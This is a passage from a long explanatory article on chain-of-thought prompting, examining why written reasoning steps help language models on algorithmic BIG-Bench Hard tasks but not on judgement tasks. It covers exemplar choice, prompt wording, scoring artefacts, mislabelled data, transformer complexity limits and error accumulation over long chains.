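Forty coin tosses often split 15 to 25, so the first case is weak evidence of harm, but fourteen tosses rarely split 2 to 12, so the second is fairly good evidence. The independent calculation gives the same result for both. Text-davinci-003's 4-point loss on Movie Recommendation could be like either case, and we would need the model's answers to each question, not just the published accuracies, to tell which.

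### What the exemplars teach

Li and colleagues also tested prompts whose three exemplars came from other BBH tasks. These exemplars show the general format of a step-by-step solution but not a method for the task being tested. One of the models was a version of PaLM 2 (Google's 2023 successor to PaLM) with extra training on code.

| Model | Same task: direct | Steps | Gain | Other tasks: direct | Steps | Gain |
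|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55 | 72 | +17 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| PaLM 2, code version | 49 | 61 | +12 | 45 | 47 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47 | 73 | +26 | 47 | 60 | +13 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 88 | +19 | 67 | 81 | +14 |

Direct answers got only slightly worse, so the exemplars mattered mostly when the model wrote out steps. Text-davinci-003 lost 12 points of its 17-point gain, which suggests it was largely following a method its exemplars showed. GPT-4 lost only 5 points of its 19-point gain, presumably because it could more often work out a method by itself.

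How much the model needs to be shown also depends on the task. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, text-davinci-003 gained 47 points with exemplars from GSM8K and still gained 41 with exemplars from elsewhere. It's less obvious how to lay out the working for a sequence of unclosed brackets than for a word problem, where the steps are mostly clear from the wording.

The exemplars explain much of the gain in older models, but not the difference between tasks. Without exemplars, Llama and Qwen still gained about 30 points on the algorithmic tasks and nothing on the judgement tasks.

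It's easy to confuse the effect of adding exemplars with the effect of showing steps. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, an open-source package for running the benchmark, offers a prompt with no exemplars, one with three exemplars that show only answers, and one with three exemplars that show steps. Comparing the first prompt with the last measures both effects together.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in the exemplars has to be correct. They rewrote the BBH exemplars so that the logic was wrong but the final answer was still right. The rewritten Boolean Expressions exemplar, for instance, reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. In a Date Understanding exemplar, the new reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

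When these prompts were run on Codex, valid exemplars gave the highest average accuracy, invalid ones came close behind, and both beat direct answering. The invalid exemplars hadn't been tuned, so better-chosen ones might have scored higher.

While preparing the experiment, they also found that three of the original BBH prompts already contained mistakes, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. The mistake in Web of Lies was little more than a misspelled name. In Navigate, the exemplar gave the wrong coordinates after a move. In Multistep Arithmetic, the exemplar changed −41 to −61 halfway through, then multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123, which is the correct answer for −41.

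The content of the steps may still matter. The invalid Boolean exemplar still gives the correct order of operations and simplifies the expression from the inside out, and a model could learn both habits from it and apply them properly. Although the experiment changed the steps in the prompt, the steps Codex wrote may often have been valid. The result does show that Codex didn't need a correct argument to copy, but it comes from one model and is an average over tasks that varied a lot.

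Models sometimes copy an exemplar's mistakes. *Our Annotations Guide for BIG-Bench Mistake*, from a project to label errors in model-written steps, reports that the first step in the Multistep Arithmetic exemplars was incorrect and that every solution the model generated contained the same first step. The researchers deleted this step before showing the solutions to annotators.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, had models write their own exemplars for BBH tasks. They kept solutions that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning, and searched for the combination that worked best on a fifth of the questions. On PaLM 2, these exemplars with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step" beat optimised instructions with randomly chosen exemplars. Three hand-written exemplars per task are therefore a fairly arbitrary choice, and a different three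 could change a task's gain from chain-of-thought by several points.

### The wording of the instruction

The wording of an instruction can have an even larger effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, had one language model propose instructions for another. They scored each proposal on a fifth of a task's questions, showed the proposer the scores, and repeated the process. These are some of the results for PaLM 2-L, a large model in the PaLM 2 family, which saw no exemplars:

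| Task | No instruction | "Let's think step by step" | A longer step-by-step instruction | Instruction found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep Arithmetic | 3.6 | 45.2 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | 21.6 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 19.6 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 36.4 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 88.0 |
| Movie Recommendation | 82.4 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 90.8 |
| Ruin Names | 78.8 | 58.0 | 76.4 | 88.0 |

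On Movie Recommendation, PaLM 2-L scored 28 points lower when told to think step by step, a drop of about seven standard errors. It scored 90.8% with the optimised instruction, but that instruction prompts the model to answer immediately, so the score doesn't show that better prompting improved the reasoning. The instruction goes at the start of the model's answer. It includes a claim that the model has already analysed the films by genre, plot, tone and so on, and ends with "is:", so that the film comes next. A shorter instruction, "The best film:", also prompts an immediate answer and scored 88.4%.

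Text-bison, a PaLM 2 model with further training to follow instructions, had no such collapse. It scored 64.8% on Movie Recommendation without an instruction and 64.0% with "Let's think step by step". It scored 91.6% with its best instruction, which was to look for a highly rated film with a similar rating from the same year. This hint about how the question's author chose the answer raised accuracy by 27 points over no instruction.

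Similarly, text-bison's accuracy on Ruin Names was 65.6% with or without the step-by-step phrase, and 83.6% with an instruction that explained the kind of pun to look for and gave examples. On both tasks, the model's errors seem to have come from lacking the criterion rather than from taking too few reasoning steps to apply it.

The search can also overfit the questions it uses. On Causal Judgement, the best instruction for PaLM 2-L scored 84.8% on the 37 or so questions used to choose it and 58.0% on the rest. On Movie Recommendation, the improvement carried over to questions the search hadn't used, where the best instruction scored 90.5%, compared with 83.0% for no instruction.

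Prompt wording matters on arithmetic too. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", and 34.0% with no instruction. Because rewording the prompt can change a score by 22 points, the exact gain on any single task doesn't mean much.

Averages over groups of tasks are steadier. Sorting all 23 tasks by what they require gives these mean gains for PaLM 2-L over no instruction:

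| Kind of task | Tasks | "Let's think step by step" | A longer step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | +9 | +8 |
| Language: computation over text | 4 | +12 | +9 |
| Language: fact-dependent | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Language: judgement | 4 | −8 | −7 |

The scores on Ruin Names differ by 18 points between the two instructions, but the averages are nearly the same. The order is the same as in the models discussed earlier, although the gains are much smaller.

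Text-bison is an exception. "Let's think step by step" changed its accuracy by less than 8 points on 21 of the 23 tasks, and Multistep Arithmetic went from 18.0% to 16.8%. The comparison is probably flawed, because an instruction-tuned model can write out some working without being told to. Text-bison may have done so, since 18% on Multistep Arithmetic is much better than other models scored when they had to answer directly. If it responded in much the same way under both prompts, the comparison couldn't show a gain from step-by-step reasoning.

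Prompt wording may also explain why written steps didn't improve text-davinci-003's score on Formal Fallacies. Text-bison scored 57.6% on the task with no instruction and 56.4% with "Let's think step by step", but 82.8% when told to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". PaLM 2-L scored only 64.0% with the same wording, so the effect may not carry over to text-davinci-003.

### Unread answers, ceilings and guessing

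Text-bison's accuracy on Disambiguation QA fell from 65.2% to 5.6% with a prompt to think step by step. Guessing would get 33%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the answers. The same thing seems to have happened with some of the smaller Flan-PaLM models.

Scoring failures can create gains as well as losses. With no instruction, PaLM 2-L scored 37.6% on Navigate, a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50%, so some of its 26-point gain probably comes from better formatting. On Web of Lies, its score fell from 54.0% to 29.6% with the longer instruction, again well below guessing. This drop probably hides a gain that is clear in other models. Scoring failures are less of a concern in the 2022 results, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex produced an answer on almost every task under every type of prompt.

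A high starting score also limits the gain. PaLM 2-L scored 99.6% on Temporal Sequences with no instruction, so reasoning steps could add at most 0.4 points. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of errors that the steps removed. For text-davinci-003, this narrows the gap between algorithmic and language tasks but doesn't close it, since the steps removed about half of the errors on the algorithmic tasks and about a fifth on the language tasks.

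High chance rates also shrink measured gains. On a yes-or-no task, a model that can solve 44% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 72%. If it improves to solving 92%, it will score 96%. Its score rises by only 24 points, while the share of questions it can solve rises by 48. Correcting for guessing would double the gains on tasks with two options, but Causal Judgement would still show no gain because its measured gain is zero.

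### Wrong labels, shortcuts and memorised questions

If a stored answer is wrong, a model that reasons well gets no credit. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 200 questions each from Logical Deduction, Object Counting and Navigate, three tasks that are also in BBH. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. They found nine badly written questions, apparently all from Object Counting, and no wrong labels. The true count could be higher, because this method misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the stored answer.

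Vendrow and colleagues say the number is low because programs generated these questions. People wrote many of the questions in the language tasks, where you'd expect disputes. In the same audit, up to 30% of the questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks had problems. A set of pronoun puzzles, the closest thing to Disambiguation QA, had 5 bad questions out of 200.

BBH's language tasks don't seem to have had a comparable audit. *Fantastic Bugs*, a Stanford AIMS Lab project that flags suspect questions for expert review, lists about a dozen benchmarks, including GSM8K and parts of the exam benchmark MMLU, but not BBH.

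A benchmark selected for being hard may contain more wrong labels, since a correct answer to a mislabeled question is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because a model had failed on them, and found that 32.4% of the labels in one half were wrong. BBH's creators selected whole tasks rather than individual questions, which should make the effect weaker, but a task with many disputed answers would still have been more likely to be included.

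Random label errors can't produce the pattern, however. Suppose a tenth of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's answers. Each wrong label reverses the score on its question, so a true gain of 30 points is measured as 24. In general, if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured gain is the true gain times (1 − 2e). Half of the labels would have to be wrong for the gain to vanish. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows that comparisons can survive bad labels in practice. Accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5% but barely changed the ranking of 103 models. This reasoning may not apply to labels that record majority opinion, as in Causal Judgement, because those "errors" may be related to how the model reasons.

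A model can answer some Geometric Shapes questions by counting drawing commands, without working out what the drawing looks like. Each straight side is one command, so the count distinguishes a pentagon from a hexagon, though not a kite from a rectangle. The task is therefore a poor test of spatial reasoning. The shortcut does little to weaken the comparison between kinds of task, since counting commands is also a procedure that benefits from being written out.

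Contamination is harder to rule out. The questions and answers have been public for years, and a model that saw them in training could recall an answer without reasoning. That would raise direct accuracy and shrink the gain. Llama 3.1, which came out two years after BBH, clearly didn't recall the answers to Multistep Arithmetic, since it got only one question in 250 right when answering directly. On Movie Recommendation, Llama's and Qwen's direct answers were about 20 points less accurate than those of the older text-davinci-003, so memorised answers probably don't explain the lack of a gain there.

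The Dyck Languages results look more suspicious. PaLM 2-L scored 94.8% without an instruction and text-bison scored 98.8%, while text-davinci-003's direct answers were right 6% of the time. Memorised questions, looser scoring or working that the models wrote unprompted could explain the gap. In any of these cases, an algorithmic task shows no measured gain, which makes the difference between kinds of task look smaller than it is.

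### Which parts of the pattern survive

The lack of a gain on judgement tasks is well supported. The average change across the four tasks is about −1 point for Llama and −2 for both Qwen and text-davinci-003, with a standard error of a little over 2 points in each case. A true average gain of more than about 4 points is therefore unlikely for any of the three models, whereas the gain on the algorithmic tasks was around 30 points. However, four tasks is a small sample, and results might differ on other judgement tasks.

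The claim that written steps make judgement worse is much weaker. The losses of PaLM 2-L and the largest Flan-PaLM are too large to be due to chance, but text-bison lost nothing on the same tasks, and a change in wording removed most of PaLM 2-L's loss on Ruin Names. Whether written steps do harm seems to depend on the model and prompt.

It is still unclear whether chain-of-thought prompting helps on the fact-dependent tasks. On the three tested on all four models (Sports Understanding, Hyperbaton and Disambiguation QA), Llama, Qwen and text-davinci-003 gained 8 to 12 points on average, while PaLM 2-L lost about 5. For each model, one task had a large influence on the average. More questions of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help resolve this, because a chain of thought can only supply a missing fact if the model has learned it and writes it down.

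## Why do written steps help with algorithmic tasks, and where do they break down?

Most algorithmic tasks in BBH require a series of small operations, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A model that answers directly has to complete the whole series in a fixed amount of computation, while one that writes out steps can do one operation at a time and read each result back from its own text. Writing out steps fails when a single step is too hard for the model, or when there are so many steps that it is likely to get one wrong.

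### One question, swap by swap

Here is an invented question in the style of Tracking Shuffled Objects. Alice, Bob, Claire, Dave and Eve each start with a ball of a different colour and then make five swaps. Which ball does Claire have at the end?

| | Alice | Bob | Claire | Dave | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| Alice and Dave swap | yellow | blue | green | red | white |
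| Dave and Bob swap | yellow | red | green | blue | white |
| Claire and Eve swap | yellow | red | white | blue | green |
| Bob and Claire swap | yellow | white | red | blue | green |
| Eve and Bob swap | yellow | green | red | blue | white |

Claire ends up with the red ball, which came from Alice by way of Dave and Bob. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, she would have ended up with the yellow ball, so a model can't find the answer just by noting who swapped with whom.

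A model that writes out the rows only has to do one swap at a time. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking, where the state is the current arrangement. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists practical examples, including following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a program does.

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen 2.5 7B has 28. A layer can combine information from the whole question at once, but a model that answers directly must produce its answer after one pass through the stack, however many swaps the question contains.

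Written steps remove that limit, because every new token gets its own trip through the stack and can draw on everything before it. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that Llama wrote an average of 136 tokens for three objects, 210 for five and 307 for seven. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how language models reason internally, describe attention heads that look back at the latest written step and carry its result forward. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens.)

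When Llama answered directly, it scored 33%, 16% and 16% on the versions with three, five and seven objects, about what guessing would get (33%, 20% and 14%). Qwen did no better than chance either. One possible reason is that models use shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on questions with a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

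### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists have proved limits on what a transformer can do in one pass. The proofs concern how a problem's difficulty grows with its input length, n, and classify problems by the kind of circuit that can solve them.

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length n. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows no faster than the logarithm of n. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰, and most researchers believe it contains more, but nobody has proved it.

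*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to represent a token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without written steps fall within this limit.

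Tracking swaps among five or more objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a method for solving it would solve every other problem in the class. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game as an everyday example. Unless TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be the same, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can directly answer swap-tracking questions of every length.

The threshold of five comes from algebra. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer can track exactly those finite systems whose changes have a property called solubility, again assuming that the two classes differ. Rearrangements of three or four objects have this property, but those of five or more do not. So in principle, one pass could handle any number of swaps among three people.

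Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add. Let t(n) be the number of steps the model may write for an input of length n, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems it can then solve:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means t(n) written steps are enough to simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The right side means the model can't solve any problem that needs more than about t(n) + log n units of memory.

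The proof of the left side uses a transformer in which each new token records one step of the machine. To read the machine's tape at a given position, the transformer finds the last step that wrote there by converting positions into vectors whose inner product is exactly 1 only when the positions match. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that spreads evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly modified way of normalising the numbers inside the network. The limit on the right side holds without those assumptions.

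Combined with later results, this gives a fairly complete picture:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A fixed number | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a machine with finite memory can solve, including swaps among any fixed number of objects |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in time limited by a power of n |

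*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) covers the case where the number of steps is fixed. A few tokens allow so few possible texts that a circuit could try them all in parallel, so writing them adds nothing fundamental. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open the possibility that logarithmic chains slightly increase a transformer's power, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) ruled this out. For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a transformer can solve more problems if the number of steps grows even slightly faster.

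*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) finds a larger contrast under a stricter assumption about precision, that the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits. In one pass, such a transformer can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. The paper also tests transformers on problems that are hard to solve in parallel, including composing permutations, the mathematical form of the shuffled-objects task. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in transformers with few layers, as you'd expect if depth limits direct answers.

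### Why the theory is only part of the explanation

These theorems are about what some transformer could compute for inputs of every length, while BBH questions are short. Thirty-two layers should be ample for three swaps, yet Llama's direct answers were no better than guesses. Its direct answers were also at chance on Web of Lies, where each new claim in the chain either keeps or reverses the previous truth value, which is a soluble kind of change. When answering directly, these models seem to be limited by what they learned to do in one pass, rather than by what the architecture allows.

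Under one such theorem, a transformer will fail at a long enough series of operations. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that for Qwen 2.5 7B the theorem only applies to prompts longer than about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, whereas benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand.

Direct answers do get worse as the number of steps grows, though, even at ordinary lengths. In a preregistered experiment, Kurtulush sorted 800 GSM8K problems by how many calculations they require. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B, with direct answers limited to 32 tokens:

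| Calculations required | Questions | Direct | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

The last row is based on only 14 questions, but the fall from 54% to 18% is based on hundreds. Accuracy with written steps hardly changed. Memorised answers don't explain the gain, because the gain rose from 54 to 60 points when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with new names and numbers.

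Training results also suggest that transformers learn far less than the theoretical limit allows. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers trained directly on swap problems failed to learn them even at the lengths in their training data. On a much easier kind of tracking, where each variable gets a value only once, transformers failed to generalize to longer sequences, while networks with recurrent layers, which update a running memory as they process a sequence, succeeded.

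### When every step follows the same rule

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) explain the uneven gains differently, by calculating how many solved examples a model needs in its prompt. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a limited number of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A problem consists of a starting state, T operations and a final state. Each operation has a table of probabilities for moving between states.

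The model sees solved examples that all use the same sequence of operations. A direct example reveals only where the process started and ended, while a chain-of-thought example also reveals every state in between. The model counts what followed what and picks the most frequent outcome. Leaving out constant factors, the number of examples it needs is:

- **Direct answering:** log(k/δ) / (μ × M²)
- **Written steps, same rule each time:** log(k/δ) / (T × π × m²)
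- **Written steps, different rules:** log(Tk/δ) / (q × m²)

Here k is the number of states and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The letters μ, π and q stand for how often the rarest state appears. The margin for a single step, m, is how much more probable the correct next state is than its closest rival, and M is the same margin for the whole chain. (The full formula for the same-rule case has a second term that also shrinks with T, and a correction for how quickly the chain visits all its states.)

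If every step follows the same rule, a five-step example shows the model that rule five times, so the model needs roughly a fifth as many examples. Written steps might not reduce the number of examples needed if each step follows a different rule, because each example then shows each rule only once.

Written steps also help when the steps are noisy. Suppose there are two states and each step leads to the correct one with probability 0.9. The margin between the correct and incorrect states is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after one step, but only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 after five. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so noise alone would make direct answering need about six times as many examples as written steps.

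The account assumes that every state appears often enough for the model to learn from it, that the correct next state is the most probable one, and that choosing the most probable state at each step leads to the most probable final answer. Wang and colleagues tested its predictions on artificial data that met these conditions. Written steps reduced the number of examples needed by more when the rule stayed the same, and their advantage grew with noise.

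This fits part of the BBH pattern. Tracking Shuffled Objects, Web of Lies and Object Counting each repeat one kind of operation, and all gain a lot. But the theory is about learning from examples in the prompt, and Llama and Qwen gained about 30 points on the algorithmic tasks without any examples. It is also unclear what counts as the same rule. "Swap two people's balls" is one rule in English, but in the mathematics, swapping Alice's ball with Bob's has a different probability table from swapping Bob's with Claire's.

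### Working out the method and carrying it out

A written solution sets out what to calculate and does the calculation. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly about where chain-of-thought prompting helps across many benchmarks, includes an experiment to separate planning from execution. In one question, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

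They compared five ways of answering:

- The model answers directly.
- The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
- The model writes a formal plan and then gives the answer immediately.
- The model writes a formal plan and then works through it step by step.
- The model writes a formal plan and an external program solves it.

The test questions came from GSM8K and a version of it with larger numbers, and from two sets of logic problems, ContextHub and FOLIO. For maths, the plan was a Python program that an interpreter could run. For logic, it was a set of formal statements that the theorem prover Z3 could solve.

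On many of the datasets and models, going straight from a finished plan to an answer gave less than half of the gain from written steps, which suggests that planning was not the main difficulty. Models needed to work through the calculation in writing to do well, particularly on maths. The external program did better still in most cases, even though Sprague and colleagues gave no credit for an unreadable maths plan and scored an unreadable plan on a multiple-choice question as a random guess.

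The external programs came with their own prompts, so the plans may have differed slightly in quality. Even so, the order of the results fits the state-tracking account that written steps mainly help a model keep track of intermediate results.

### What happens when Python does the work

Chain of Code, Li and colleagues' method, provides the same kind of evidence for BBH itself. The model writes a program for each question, and Python runs it line by line. If Python can't run a line, a language model predicts the result, and Python continues. To count the fruits in a list, for instance, the program loops over the items and calls "is_fruit", a function that doesn't exist. The language model therefore classifies each item as a fruit or not, and Python does the counting.

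These are the average accuracies for text-davinci-003:

| | Direct | Chain of thought | Python alone | Chain of Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 41 | 71 | 80 | 95 |
| Language tasks | 67 | 74 | 18 | 74 |
| All tasks | 55 | 72 | 48 | 84 |

On the algorithmic tasks, Chain of Code removed most of the errors that chain of thought left. Python alone averaged 80%, but this includes scores of zero on Logical Deduction and Navigate. On the other nine tasks, direct answers averaged 38%, chains of thought 69% and Python 98%. The model could therefore nearly always write a correct program for these questions, even when it couldn't reliably carry out the same kind of procedure itself.

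For five of those nine tasks, the same program works for every question, so the model only had to copy it from the exemplars. Object Counting, Tracking Shuffled Objects and Web of Lies are better evidence, because each question needs new code. Python scored between 96% and 98% on all three.

Running code made no difference on average across the language tasks, but it changed accuracy on some of them. Accuracy on Hyperbaton rose from 64% with a chain of thought to 98% with code. The program numbers the types of adjective in their usual order, the language model identifies each adjective's type, and Python checks whether the numbers go up. On Ruin Names, accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. There is no known rule for humour that Python could apply, and splitting the question into functions apparently lowered accuracy.

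Li and colleagues also had the language model play the part of Python and work out the program's result itself. In one version, it gave only the final answer. In another, it wrote down the value of each variable after every line. Both versions began with a program, so comparing them isolates the benefit of recording intermediate results:

| Task | Direct | Model states the program's result | Model records values after each line | Python runs the program |
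|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 25 | 24 | 71 | 96 |
| Web of Lies | 54 | 50 | 96 | 97 |
| Object Counting | 30 | 50 | 57 | 98 |
| Word Sorting | 51 | 54 | 54 | 100 |
| Dyck Languages | 6 | 7 | 1 | 99 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

On Tracking Shuffled Objects, a program alone did not help the model, but its score rose from 24% to 71% when it also recorded who held what. This is the clearest evidence on BBH that the gain comes from storing intermediate results rather than from having a better plan.

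Recording values made no difference on Word Sorting and Multistep Arithmetic, and lowered the score on Dyck Languages. Python can sort a list or evaluate a long sum in one line, so the programs for these tasks probably did most of the work in a single line. If so, recording values after each line wouldn't have divided the work into smaller steps.

The advantage of running code depends on the prompt and the model. With exemplars from the same task, text-davinci-003 scored 84% with Chain of Code and 72% with a chain of thought. With exemplars from other tasks, the gap halved, to 61% against 55%. GPT-4 gained only 3 points with exemplars from the same task, scoring 91% with Chain of Code and 88% with a chain of thought. A model gains less from running its steps in Python if it is already good at carrying them out itself.

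### Word Sorting and Dyck Languages

Written steps didn't help text-davinci-003 with Word Sorting, probably because even a direct answer is a list that records the model's progress. The model writes one word, then finds the next one alphabetically. A chain of thought adds comparisons between letters, which are awkward for models that read text as tokens, and a single missing or repeated word makes the whole answer wrong.

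Dyck Languages gained 44 points but only reached 50%. Take the invented sequence ( [ { } ] { as an example. The model has to keep a list of the brackets that are still open and update it after each symbol:

| Symbol | Brackets still open |
|---|---|
| ( | ( |
| [ | ( [ |
| { | ( [ { |
| } | ( [ |
| ] | ( |
| { | ( { |

The answer is } followed by ). Each update is easy, but the model has to copy the rest of the list correctly every time, and real questions are much longer. Losing one bracket usually makes the answer wrong.

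Performance on both tasks turned out to depend partly on the quality of the model. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, tested a mid-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on all of BBH. With ordinary chain-of-thought exemplars, it scored 91% on Word Sorting, 63% on Dyck Languages and 100% on Tracking Shuffled Objects. They then rewrote the exemplars as a log of named steps, showing each step's input and output but no code. Dyck Languages rose to 76% and Multistep Arithmetic from 74% to 88%, while Geometric Shapes fell from 53% to 40%. A stricter format evidently helps a model keep its place in some procedures but hinders it in others.

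This format also allowed them to sort the mistakes into two kinds. In a local error, one step is wrong. In a non-local error, every step looks right but the answer is wrong, because the model picked up the wrong procedure from the exemplars. Most wrong answers contained a local error, especially on the language tasks, whose procedures are simpler. More exact arithmetic or copying would fix many local errors, but it wouldn't help a model that is following the wrong procedure.

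### How errors add up over long chains

The simplest model of a long chain assumes that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the final answer wrong. Over n steps:

accuracy = pⁿ

A model that gets 98% of its steps right would solve about 67% of 20-step problems (0.98²⁰) and 13% of 100-step problems. To solve 90% of the 20-step problems, it would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

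The three versions of Tracking Shuffled Objects offer a rough test. Suppose there are as many swaps as objects and each swap is one step. Llama's 63% on three objects then implies that it gets 86% of swaps right, and Qwen's 82% implies 94%. The formula predicts how they should do on the longer versions:

| Objects | Llama, predicted | Llama, actual | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
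| 5 | 46 | 58 | 72 | 84 |
| 7 | 34 | 45 | 63 | 74 |

Both models did 11 or 12 points better than predicted on each of the longer versions, probably because many of their mistakes had nothing to do with the number of swaps. Misreading the question or picking the wrong letter at the end is about as likely with three objects as with seven. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because guessing helps most when there are only three options. If each model loses a fixed share of questions to mistakes unrelated to the number of swaps, the decline from three objects to seven implies that Llama gets about 92% of swaps right and Qwen about 97%. There are only three data points per model, so these estimates illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

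Independence fails for other reasons too. Some questions are harder than others, so errors cluster in them and leave more of the remaining chains free of mistakes. A mistake about Dave's ball doesn't matter if that ball never reaches the person the question asks about. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. But p may fall as the text gets longer and there is more to track, which would lower accuracy.

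If an answer can be wrong only when some step is wrong, accuracy has a lower bound even when errors in different steps are not independent. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances for each step, so 20 steps with a 2% error rate each give an accuracy of at least 60%. If all the errors fell in the same few chains, accuracy could be as high as 98%.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, use this limit to explain why evidence on long reasoning conflicts. They cite research by Shojaee and colleagues (2025) in which long reasoning lowered accuracy on simple tasks, but also DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that does very well at maths with long, convoluted chains.

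One explanation is that the benefit of written steps depends on how many possible answers they have to narrow down. On this account, each step is a choice between m options, and its error rate grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model's representation of the text effectively uses. If d were 2, a direct choice between 1,000 answers would have an error proportional to 1,000, while three successive choices between ten options would have an error proportional to at most 30. With only four possible answers, one choice between four options and two choices between two would both give 4, so the extra step wouldn't help. Once the choices are small enough, dividing them further only adds opportunities for error.

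Experiments on longer problems give mixed results. Kurtulush found almost no decline in accuracy on GSM8K with written steps, up to about seven calculations. Pan and colleagues found that the gain from a chain of thought shrank quickly once block-stacking planning problems became more complex than the examples in the prompt. That looks more like a failure to extend the method than a steady build-up of small errors.

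The most demanding test, StateBench from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, includes sequences of up to about 64,000 state changes. Several of the strongest Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each change simply gave a variable a new value. Their accuracy declined sharply with length when the new value depended on the old one or when variables swapped values, and it fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems. If writing out the state took ten tokens per change, 64,000 changes would take 640,000 tokens, so on the longest sequences a model may reach its token limit or start skipping steps well before ordinary errors accumulate.

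## Can written steps supply a fact that the question leaves out?

Written steps can bring in a fact that the question leaves out, but only if the model has already learned it. They help most with facts that a model has stored but can't produce right away. If the model never learned the fact, more steps can at best lead to an educated guess, and long reasoning makes some models more likely to answer with a bad guess.

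### One sentence, three chains

One question in Sports Understanding is whether "Nazem Kadri was out at home" is plausible. Answering it requires knowing that Kadri plays ice hockey and that being out at home is part of baseball, but the question includes neither fact. Of the three chains of thought below, the first two are invented, and the third paraphrases one that Wei and colleagues report from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

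| | Chain of thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Kadri plays hockey. Being out at home is part of baseball, not hockey. | No (correct) |
| Omitted premise | Kadri is a professional athlete. Being out at home is part of baseball. | Yes (wrong) |
| False premise | Kadri plays hockey. Being out at home is part of hockey. | Yes (wrong) |

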